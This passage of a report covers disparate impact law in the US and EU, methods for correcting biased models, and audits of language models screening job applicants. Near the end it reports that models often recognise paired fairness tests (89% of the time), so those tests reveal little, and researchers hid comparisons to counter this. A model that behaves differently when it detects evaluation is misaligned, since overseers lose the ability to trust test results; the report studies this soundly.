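In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). On 30 September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, stopped investigating complaints based solely on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules, with immediate effect (National Law Review, *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations*, 2025). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact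 Liability Under Title VI* notes that unequal results can still serve as evidence of intent in Title VI cases.

The housing department also proposed to drop its discriminatory-effects rule, and state attorneys general objected that it had given no reasoned explanation and had halved the usual 60-day comment period (Orrick, 2026). In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to state in its lending rules that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not support disparate impact claims. Under that change, the challenge to the postcode points used by Dana's lender would depend largely on state law.

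The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on Title VII followed on 9 June 2026. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race, and it would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. Each of the three steps becomes harder for the claimant:

- The claimant must show, from the first pleading onwards, that the specific practice caused the disparity.
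- The employer need only show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and similar requirements count as job-related unless shown otherwise.
- The claimant must prove that an alternative would work equally well, taking cost into account. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The invented employer would probably win under this version, because it could say without a validation study that people with recent experience need less training. The opinion criticizes the Uniform Guidelines for listing 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study alone.

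Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the office has misdescribed how the standard of proof works and misread the statute's text and purpose, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The facts of *Griggs* support them, because the employer lost despite a finding that it had not intended to discriminate. The office has to explain this by arguing that there was at least a serious risk that the employer did intend to. The office's stronger argument comes from *Ricci* and a 2015 housing case, in which the Court warned that liability based on statistics alone could push organisations towards quotas.

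Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Workers can still sue, but employers will presumably borrow the opinion's arguments in their defense, and a court may eventually adopt them.

The EEOC has been withdrawing the documents that builders used to consult. Its guidance on AI in hiring is no longer on its website, the National Law Review found. In July 2026 it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, according to Ogletree Deakins, and proposed to end the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workers, according to CUPA-HR (2026). In October it rescinded its guidance on criminal records but said employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted because of it. The EEOC also plans to rescind its part in the Uniform Guidelines.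 In its agenda, it projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, and it said the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, the National Law Review reported.

### What the states require

*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 14 states issued joint guidance on 17 September 2026 that disparate impact remains valid under both state and federal law. An employer that hires nationally therefore gains little from the federal retreat, because it still has to meet the strictest state's rules or run different systems in different places.

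Illinois has the most direct rule for the postcode example. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has forbidden employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, or from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions.

California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias, how well they tested, and what they did about the results. This gives builders a reason to test, but if a test finds a problem and nobody fixes it, the result could hurt the employer later. New Jersey's disparate impact rules, in force since December 2025, cover housing and lending as well as employment, and they also address automated tools.

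Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature delayed that law, then replaced it in May 2026. The new law applies from January 2027 and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. The state's ordinary discrimination law still applies to decisions made with software.

### Mobley v. Workday

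The leading US case on hiring software tests whether a tool's supplier can be liable along with the employers that use it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes, and that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Workday could be liable if employers had handed it the task of rejecting candidates, as Mobley alleged. Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim as a group. Neither ruling decided whether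 the software discriminates.

In the latest major ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin held that California's discrimination law could cover out-of-state applicants for jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). At a hearing, she had called the company's contrary argument "odd" because it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of every state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but claims covering Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

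She also let stand a claim that the software uses signs of disability, including gaps in employment history. Dana lost five points for such a gap. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits. That does not fully answer a claim about proxies, but the applicants still have to prove that the tools use gaps in this way and that disabled people are disadvantaged as a result.

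Sellers reports that court filings put the number of applications rejected through Workday's tools at about 1.1 billion. That figure indicates the scale of the case but doesn't measure how many people the software wrongly turned down. The Justice Department's June opinion may matter less here than it first appears, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out age discrimination claims.

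A second case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, concerns consumer reporting rather than discrimination. Mills reports that the applicants argue a company that compiles data about them and scores them is a consumer reporting agency. If they win, applicants could gain a right to see and correct the information. Someone in Dana's position could then explain a career gap before it counted against her.

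### The European Union

EU law makes a similar division. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. EU rules on race and sex cover work and many goods and services, while those on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only work, though national law often gives broader protection.

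Direct discrimination is lawful only under specific exceptions, and accurate statistics are rarely one of them. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers use actuarial data to charge men and women different premiums. The result is similar to the one in *Manhart*.

Using a proxy for a protected trait can lead to a claim of direct or indirect discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters at normal height in most places but about six metres up in a mostly Roma district, where customers could not read them. The Court said that this would be direct discrimination if the company had chosen the policy for reasons connected with ethnicity. If not, it could still be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to show that nothing less harmful would have prevented tampering. A shopkeeper who was not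 Roma could bring the case because the policy harmed her too. A court could ask the same two questions about a lender that penalises a postcode.

Opacity can also count against the organisation. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court held that if a pay system is impossible to understand and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. A company that can't explain its model may struggle to prove this.

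EU law leaves somewhat more room for corrections than US law because it expressly permits positive action, but the Court of Justice has read that permission narrowly in employment. An employer may prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are underrepresented, provided it considers each candidate's circumstances. It may not give women automatic priority, so a lower threshold for every member of one group would be hard to defend.

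Testing for bias also raises a data protection problem. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. It does not count sex or age as sensitive, so testing for bias based on those is easier. The AI Act of 2024 created an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it.

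The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the Act in 2026, would have extended this exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. The strictness of the necessity test was contested, so builders should rely on the adopted wording rather than on summaries of the proposal. Even where the exception allows a builder to process someone's ethnicity to correct a model, it does not permit treating that person differently when the model is used.

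The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems for recruitment, creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits. Providers will have to manage risks, examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Organisations using the systems will have to assign competent staff to oversee them, and public bodies and lenders, among others, will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. The Act does not specify which fairness criterion to use or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

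The Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Equality and data protection law apply in the meantime, and they also cover systems that may fall outside the AI Act. For example, the Dutch student-grant profile used simple rules written by people. The Act's definition of AI generally excludes such rules, but they could still discriminate indirectly.

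### Common corrections and their legal risk

The ratings below are for hiring and lending. They are rough judgements, and national or state law can change them.

| Correction | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a biased label for everyone | Low | Low |
| Ask people about their circumstances | Low, but employers generally can't ask about disability before a job offer | Low, though answers about health are sensitive data |
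| Remove a proxy that predicts little | Low if the recorded reason is poor prediction; disputed if the aim is racial balance | Low |
| Choose the least discriminatory of several equally good models | Moderate: supports a defence to impact claims, but the strict view treats a race-based motive as discrimination | Low, and may help show that the chosen means were necessary |
| Use group data in training but not in decisions | Moderate and unsettled | Low to moderate; sensitive data need a legal basis |
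| Use group membership in the score | High; lending rules bar race and sex | High outside narrow exceptions |
| Set a different threshold for each group | High; Title VII bans different cut-offs on employment tests | High if automatic |
| Discard results after seeing who succeeded | High without the strong evidence *Ricci* requires | Moderate to high, depending on the reason |
| Keep group data only for audits | Low for employers; lenders generally can't ask about race outside mortgages, except for certain self-tests | Low for sex and age; strict conditions for ethnicity and other sensitive data |

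## Correcting the model

Once builders know which corrections the law allows, they can make them in the training data, the training process, or the rule that turns scores into decisions. The methods in this section are for models trained on tables with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them. Some methods require data on a person's group at the moment of decision, while others use group data only during development.

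### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing makes some rows of the training file count for more than others, so that group and label no longer go together. Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML*, credit the method to Kamiran and Calders. Each row gets the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is how common each combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose a dataset has 50 people from each of two groups, with 30 positive labels in group A and 10 in group B.

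| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 30 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 20 |
| Group A, negative | 20 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
| Group B, positive | 10 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 2 | 20 |
| Group B, negative | 40 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |

Each group now has a weighted positive rate of 20 out of 50, or 40%. The builder needs group membership to calculate the weights, but the finished model doesn't need it to make decisions.

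The guarantee covers only the weighted data, in which group and label are not linked. The model's decisions may still differ between groups because its other inputs differ between groups. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues report in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) that models trained on data corrected beforehand were still substantially unfair.

Reweighing works best when the difference between groups is itself an error in the records. The benefits office described earlier scored claimants with inconsistent paperwork at 16% in the north of its city and 8% in the south, only because it had inspected the north twice as often. Reweighing the files by district and recorded breach changes those scores to 12.2% and 11.8%, so an office with a threshold of 10% would investigate both. If northerners really did break the rules twice as often, the same weights would hide a real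 difference. They also can't identify the rule-breakers whom inspectors missed. (Amsterdam reweighted the data for its welfare model too, with results that a later section describes.)

### Penalising unequal rates during training

Agarwal and colleagues' own method, called reductions, is a contest between a learner and a penalty-setter. The learner is any ordinary training algorithm that accepts weighted data. The penalty-setter is a formula that makes unequal rates more expensive until the learner avoids them. With a single limit on the gap between two groups, both work on the same total:

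L = error + λ × (gap − allowed gap)

The learner trains a model to make L as small as possible, while the penalty-setter sets the penalty λ to make L as large as possible. If the gap is too wide after a round, the penalty-setter raises λ. This changes how much each training row adds to L, and the learner trains again. According to Microsoft Research's *Machine Learning for fair decisions* (2018), about five rounds are enough in practice.

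Suppose Dana's lender wants to flag minority and majority applicants at the same rate. Its threshold of 30 is equivalent to a cost of 7 for a missed default and 3 for a wrongful flag. There are 200 minority and 800 majority applicants, so flagging one more minority applicant widens the gap in rates four times as much as flagging one more majority applicant narrows it. If the penalty adds 1 to the cost of flagging a minority applicant, it therefore subtracts 0.25 from the cost of flagging a majority applicant. A model that used ethnicity would then apply a threshold of 40 to minority applicants and 27.5 to majority applicants.

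The lender's model has only the postcode. Of the 360 applicants in the north, 160 belong to the minority, so flagging a northerner adds an average penalty of 0.31. The threshold therefore rises to 33 in the north and falls to 28 elsewhere. Dana lives in the north and scores 34, so the lender still flags her. If the gap remains too wide and the penalty doubles, the northern threshold rises to 36 and she gets her loan.

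A model that never receives anyone's ethnicity can still favour a group through a proxy. The proxy is as imprecise as it was when it disadvantaged the minority. Majority applicants in the north also benefit, while the 40 minority applicants who live elsewhere face a stricter threshold than before.

On the training data, the method comes close to the lowest error possible within the allowed gap, provided the learner solves each weighted problem well. The gap may be wider on new data. The method usually produces a mixture of models, and the system draws one at random for each decision, so two applicants with identical files could get different answers. A lender that finds this unacceptable can try a fixed set of penalties and keep one model, though this may reduce accuracy.

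The method can enforce demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds. It can't enforce predictive parity or calibration, because these compare people the model has placed in the same category, and which people are in each category changes when the model changes.

The setting for the allowed gap is easy to misread because the full method compares each group with the whole population, not with other groups. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on correction methods, warns that the gap between two groups can be twice the limit. With a limit of five points, for example, one group can be five points above the average and another five below.

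### Setting a threshold for each group

A simpler correction keeps the model unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to choose the thresholds using only people's scores, groups and outcomes. Suppose a clinic screens two groups, A and B, each with 100 sick and 900 healthy people, and refers anyone who scores above 30. Its records for group B are less complete, so the score is less accurate for that group.

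| | Sick people referred | Healthy people referred |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 30 | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Group B, threshold 30 | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Group B, threshold 20 | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 (20%) |

Lowering group B's threshold to 20 achieves equal opportunity. The clinic finds 20 more sick people and makes 90 more unnecessary referrals. Group A loses nothing if the clinic has spare capacity.

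Equalised odds would also require the clinic to refer the same share of healthy people in each group. The score is too accurate in group A for any single threshold to refer 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, so the clinic would have to split the group at random. It could apply the threshold of 30 to 80% of group A, refer another 16% without looking at their scores, and turn away the remaining 4%. Both groups would then have the same error rates, but the clinic would send 135 more healthy people in group A for tests without finding any more sick people in either group.

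Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria give the decision maker a reason to collect better data, because a score that works badly for one group now worsens the decision maker's own results. The clinic could avoid those 135 referrals by improving group B's records, but until it does, healthy patients in group A are worse off too. Tolerating a small gap can avoid the problem. In an example from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), allowing a gap of five points made random decisions unnecessary.

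Group thresholds equalise the chosen rates for people like those in the data used to set them. If the score is close to the best possible prediction, the decisions are close to the most accurate ones that meet the criterion. The system has to use each person's group in every decision, which is why the method carries a high legal risk in US hiring and lending.

Setting thresholds also gets complicated when people belong to several groups. If women have one threshold and Black applicants have another, both apply to a Black woman. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an efficient way to set thresholds for overlapping groups, but its accuracy guarantee depends on the scores being reliable within those groups.

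### Checking many subgroups at once

Scores are multicalibrated when they are calibrated within each of many subgroups, including overlapping ones. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea. Here are 400 of a lender's applicants, all with a score of 20.

| | Women | Men | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 30 of 100 default | 10 of 100 default | 20% |
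| Majority | 10 of 100 default | 30 of 100 default | 20% |
| Together | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The score is ten points too low for minority women and majority men, and ten points too high for minority men and majority women, but an auditor who checked ethnicity and sex separately would find it perfectly calibrated.

The original algorithm looks for a subgroup and a range of scores where the predictions are wrong, corrects them, and repeats. In this case it might raise the minority women's scores to 30. These women would then join the applicants who already scored 30, which could make that score miscalibrated, so the algorithm has to check again.

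Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, define the property as

|E[h(X) × g(f(X)) × (Y − f(X))]| ≤ α × τ

for every subgroup h and range of scores g. Here f(X) is the person's score, Y is the outcome, h is 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for others, and g is 1 for scores in the range and 0 otherwise. The number α sets how much error the builder will accept, and τ adjusts that limit for each subgroup.

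The adjustment matters for small groups. If the lender has 10,000 applicants, the 100 minority women are 1% of them, so their ten-point error counts as only 0.1 points on the left-hand side. If every subgroup had the same limit, that error would count no more than a 0.1-point error for everybody. A smaller τ tightens the limit for small subgroups.

Multicalibrated scores mean roughly the same thing in every subgroup the builder specified. They don't generally equalise selection rates or error rates, and the theorems described earlier show why they often can't. Multicalibration also defines subgroups by the model's inputs, so a builder who wants calibration within ethnic groups generally has to let the model use ethnicity.

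Companies have seldom used multicalibration. Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, say this is because earlier methods were slow, sometimes made predictions worse and needed someone to list every subgroup by hand. Their own method needs only a list of data columns. It trains decision trees on those columns and the existing score, repeats this with the corrected scores, and stops when predictions for held-back data no longer improve. Meta uses it in hundreds of models. It beat a standard calibration method in 24 of 27 live trials, and across more than 120 models it improved a common measure of prediction error in 88.7% of cases. These results are good evidence that the method works at scale, but better predictions for Meta's products don't show that it reduced discrimination.

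Some models don't need a separate correction after training. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that ordinary training sometimes left little miscalibration to correct, although a further correction generally helped. Holding back data for that correction also leaves less for training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which ordinary calibration gave better results across subgroups than splitting the data. A builder should therefore measure miscalibration before deciding whether to correct it.

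### Searching among equally accurate models

A builder can train many models and choose the one with the smallest disparity, instead of forcing one model to meet a criterion. Models with almost the same accuracy often make different mistakes, a phenomenon called model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company that makes some effort will almost certainly find a less discriminatory model that is equally accurate, unless it already has the least discriminatory one. The builder uses group data to compare the finished models, but the chosen model doesn't need that data to make decisions.

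Equal selection rates don't necessarily make a model less accurate, though a company might argue that they do. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) calculated when they must in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* Take the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%. A rule that selects all 700 people who have the outcome, plus 300 people from group B who don't, would select 500 from each group. One measure of accuracy is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This rule scores 77 points (100% minus 23%), while the system in the example scored 69 (80% minus 11% overall). By this measure, a rule with equal selection rates can do better than that system.

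The calculation shows that a trade-off is mathematically avoidable unless the model is already very accurate. But a builder may still be unable to find a usable model with equal selection rates, because the rule picks people by their true outcomes, which nobody knows in advance.

Laufer and colleagues then tried a simple search. They trained thousands of models on random resamples of the data, drew 100 of them, picked the one with the lowest disparity on a second set of data, and tested it on a third. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100, in percentage points. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

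| Data and type of model | Change in disparity | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Income data, decision tree | −4.5 | −1.1 |
| Income data, logistic regression | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Income data, random forest | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| German credit data, decision tree | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| German credit data, logistic regression | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| German credit data, random forest | −0.6 | +0.3 |

The reductions in disparity on the income data also appeared when the models were tested on new people, and the random forest's predictions improved too. None of the changes on the German data was statistically significant, probably because that data set is small and the initial disparity was tiny. A lender with only a thousand past loans shouldn't expect much from a search like this.

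The search can also reject a model that turns out to be fairer. On new income data, the chosen model was the least discriminatory of the 100 in 73% of trials for decision trees, but in only 37% for random forests. For this reason, Laufer and colleagues argue against punishing a company merely because it considered and rejected a fairer model.

They also warn against judging an alternative on data that its builder has already seen. A model that memorises old cases can have perfect accuracy on one data set and no disparity on another, yet be useless for the next applicant. Their definition therefore requires that an alternative can reasonably be expected to do better in future.

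A builder can stop looking for a less discriminatory model when the expected reduction in the gap isn't worth the cost of training another one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate an upper limit on that reduction. The simplest version multiplies the smallest gap found so far by an upper estimate of the chance that the next model will have a smaller one. If the best model has an eight-point gap and that chance is at most 5%, another model should reduce the gap by no more than 0.4 points on average.

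Researchers trained about 4 million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Disparities often varied by about 20 percentage points between models of the same type, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a point. Each model cost about $0.00004, so expense is a poor excuse for not searching for a less discriminatory model at this scale. A bank's models are larger and cost more to train. They would also probably differ less from one another, because a bank has far more data than the 3,000 records used here.

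In practice, searches are often more limited. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about US lending. Most described "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input at a time and retrains the model. That would catch a deduction for career gaps, but it can fail when several inputs carry the same information. Several engineers considered the method outdated. A few firms instead train thousands of models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best.

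Other firms tolerate no loss of performance, which can rule out almost every alternative. One specialist pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, yet reject an alternative that would reduce a disparity with a smaller loss. That criticism seems fair. A builder can avoid the inconsistency by setting a single tolerance for both retraining and choosing between models, before looking at the alternatives.

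Many lenders also keep data on race away from the people who build models. One engineer said that modellers whose model failed the disparity test would be told to change it but not shown the results. Another firm lets modellers run an automatic test but limits the number of runs, because unlimited runs would let them work the demographic information back into the model. Lenders may now face less pressure to search for less discriminatory models, because since the interviews the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has finalised its rule removing disparate impact from its lending regulations.

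### What the comparisons show

Cruz and Hardt compared these methods by training 11,000 models, mostly on US census data, with ordinary training and five correction methods. For each task, they then took the model with the most accurate scores and set a separate threshold for each group to keep the gap in error rates within various limits. At every limit, this was at least as accurate as all the other methods.

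Earlier studies often favoured more elaborate methods because they compared methods built on different underlying models, and because they required exact equality from group thresholds while letting other methods leave a gap. Cruz and Hardt gave every method the same tolerance. To see how good each model's scores were, they also removed the method's correction by choosing the thresholds that made the model most accurate. On three of the five census tasks, the best scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, so such methods can improve the scores.

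*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) partly supports this. In most of its tests, corrections made after training could reach smaller gaps between groups than constrained training could, although constrained training was sometimes more accurate. Correcting the data did worst in Cruz and Hardt's tests. One such method achieved small gaps only with a steep loss of accuracy.

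Group thresholds perform best, but they are also the method that US law is most likely to forbid for lenders and employers. Constrained training or a search among models may be the best option left to them. A hospital that can lawfully use group membership should try group thresholds first.

The ranking applies to error rates in large tables of data, and a small data set could produce a different ranking. An earlier comparison of seven methods, summarised by Parziale and colleagues, found that the results depended on the task, the model, the protected characteristic and the measure of fairness. In their own tests, ordinary data preparation, such as filling in missing values, improved fairness significantly in credit data but not in income data. Using a language model instead doesn't seem to help, since *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that conventional corrections consistently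 outperformed language-model methods on real tables of data.

### How corrections fail

A correction can close a gap by harming the group that was doing better, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call levelling down. The clinic could have achieved equal opportunity by raising group A's threshold until it missed 40 sick people in that group too. The gap would be zero, but 20 more sick people would go without a referral. The gap alone doesn't show whether group A's threshold was raised or group B's was lowered, so builders should report each group's rates before and after the correction.

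*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods on tabular data and found that gains for one group came with losses for another. The sign of levelling down is a loss for one group with no matching gain for anyone else. The losses in these tests aren't necessarily levelling down, because some losses are unavoidable when capacity is fixed.

Harm to a subgroup is harder to notice because it may go unmeasured. The penalty at Dana's lender narrowed the overall gap but made loans harder to get for minority applicants outside the north. Checking ethnicity and postcode together would reveal this. Yet one engineer told Black and colleagues that credit firms mostly test for race and sex, although the law protects other groups too. Some interviewees also said reducing disparities for many groups at once is very difficult. A builder who can't correct every disparity should still measure them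 all, pooling several months of decisions where a subgroup is small.

Corrections can also stop working when the population changes, because the weights, penalties and thresholds all come from old data. The lender's lenient northern threshold originally covered 80% of minority applicants and 25% of majority ones. If 80 minority applicants moved out of the north and 80 majority applicants moved in, it would cover 40% and 35%. Most of the correction would disappear without anyone changing the model. The lender can detect this earliest from selection rates, which it can calculate as soon as it makes its decisions. Error rates may take years, because they depend on who repays.

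The most serious failure is to correct a sound model to fit a biased label. Once the benefits office removes the district from its model, the model's flags are equally reliable in both halves of the city. But the old files miss more breaches in the south, so when the flags are tested against them, they appear to be right 16% of the time in the north and 8% in the south. A builder who tried to equalise those figures would cut investigations in the south and recreate the original bias.

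Builders can practice handling this problem on artificial data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes software for testing how well corrections work when the data is biased. For its real files, the office would need to recalculate the figures from random checks. If the gap between the districts disappears, the old records are at fault and the model should stay as it is.

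## Testing and correcting language models that judge people

The corrections in the previous section start from a table of past cases. An employer that uses a language model (software such as ChatGPT, which replies to text with text) to read job applications often has no such table, and there is no column for sex or ethnicity to delete. Another company trained the model, usually on data the employer can't inspect. But the employer can submit the same application twice with one detail changed and compare the answers.

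### The paired test

Economists have long tested human employers this way. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, in which a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. A language model is easier to test than an employer because it can judge both versions of an application without any memory of the first.

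Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, made 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job postings. The two applications in a pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans. The researchers asked 14 models whether to give each applicant a phone interview. The oldest, GPT-3.5, gave the same answer to both applicants in 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the white-named applicant, and in 443 only the Black-named one, so the gap was

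(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

Only the 1,396 pairs with different answers provide evidence about bias. If names had no effect, those pairs should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

The paired test doesn't require anyone to know which applicants would do the job well, so it avoids biased or missing labels. But it can't show whether the model picks good applicants. It can reveal disparate treatment, but it provides little evidence of disparate impact. If a model marks Dana down for her two-year career gap, it may mark down a man with the same gap just as much, and the test won't detect a problem.

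In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of this kind on the company's own model, Claude 2.0. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. They then filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups for each question, which made 9,450 prompts (texts given to a model).

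The researchers recorded the probability p that the model assigned to "yes" and converted it to log odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. A group's discrimination score is roughly its average log odds minus the average for the comparison group, 60-year-old white men. If the comparison group has a 50% chance of a yes, a group with a score of +1 has a 73% chance.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and it disfavoured older people. The racial effects were smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the person's race. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or telling it to ignore demographic details, cut the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%, and otherwise changed its decisions little. The fix looked easy and effective, but each prompt described a person in only a paragraph, and the researchers said that good results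 on their test would not justify using a model for such decisions.

### What the hiring audits found

Later audits have asked models for different kinds of answers. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, and Keita and colleagues asked for a salary, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, asked for scores out of ten on résumés in the standard Japanese format. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked for ratings, decisions and rankings, and tested models on lending and medical triage as well as hiring.

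| Audit | Models | Size | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 pairs per model for race, 48,048 for gender | The 2023 model favours white and male names. Later models show no gap or favour Black names (by up to 3.0 points) and female names (by up to 5.8 points) |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | 5, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o | 60 résumés, 43,200 requests | Women score 0.16 points higher out of ten |
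| Keita and colleagues | 5, mostly older | 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions | Men get salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra | 36 profiles, 40,726 requests | None of 36 planned comparisons shows a reliable gap |

A 2025 audit by An and colleagues tested language models on more than 360,000 résumés. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the models in this audit gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. These effects would partly cancel out in a simple comparison of Black and white applicants.

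### Why the results disagree

Part of the answer is that the models differ. OpenAI's models favoured white names by 2.1 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.6 points in 2024, and showed no reliable gap in 2026. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected the bias in their training data and then moved towards neutrality. This explanation is plausible, but their evidence for the earlier bias comes from a single model. A model's release date also doesn't reliably predict its bias. Meta released two Llama models four months apart, and the smaller one favoured Black names by 3.0 points while the larger one showed no reliable gap.

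The same model can also favour different groups in different tasks. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ChatGPT was more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but recommended paying them less. An employer that audited only which candidates the model chose to interview would miss the pay gap.

Audits also differ in what they change. Keita and colleagues changed names, titles and pronouns, but they also described women with words such as "empathetic" and "people manager" and men with words such as "decisive" and "technical lead". Much of the salary gap came from this wording. When the male and female versions of 300 résumés used the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. I wouldn't count the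 whole gap as gender bias, since a technical lead and a people manager may do different jobs. But real applicants do describe themselves differently, and a test that changes only the name will miss the effect of that wording.

Models can often tell that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models requests they had answered earlier and asked what each request was for. When the four applicants in a request differed only in name, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They had also ranked all four applicants equally in every such case. Recognising the test may not explain the equal rankings, because the models also ranked applicants equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. They may just have noticed that the applications were otherwise identical. Either way, such a test reveals little about how a model ranks real applicants.

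The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applicants of varying quality, and the models identified it as a fairness test only 2% of the time. They still found no reliable racial gap in the rankings. For hiring, they could rule out even a small penalty against Black applicants, but the lending and triage tests weren't sensitive enough to do so. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as any from race or gender.

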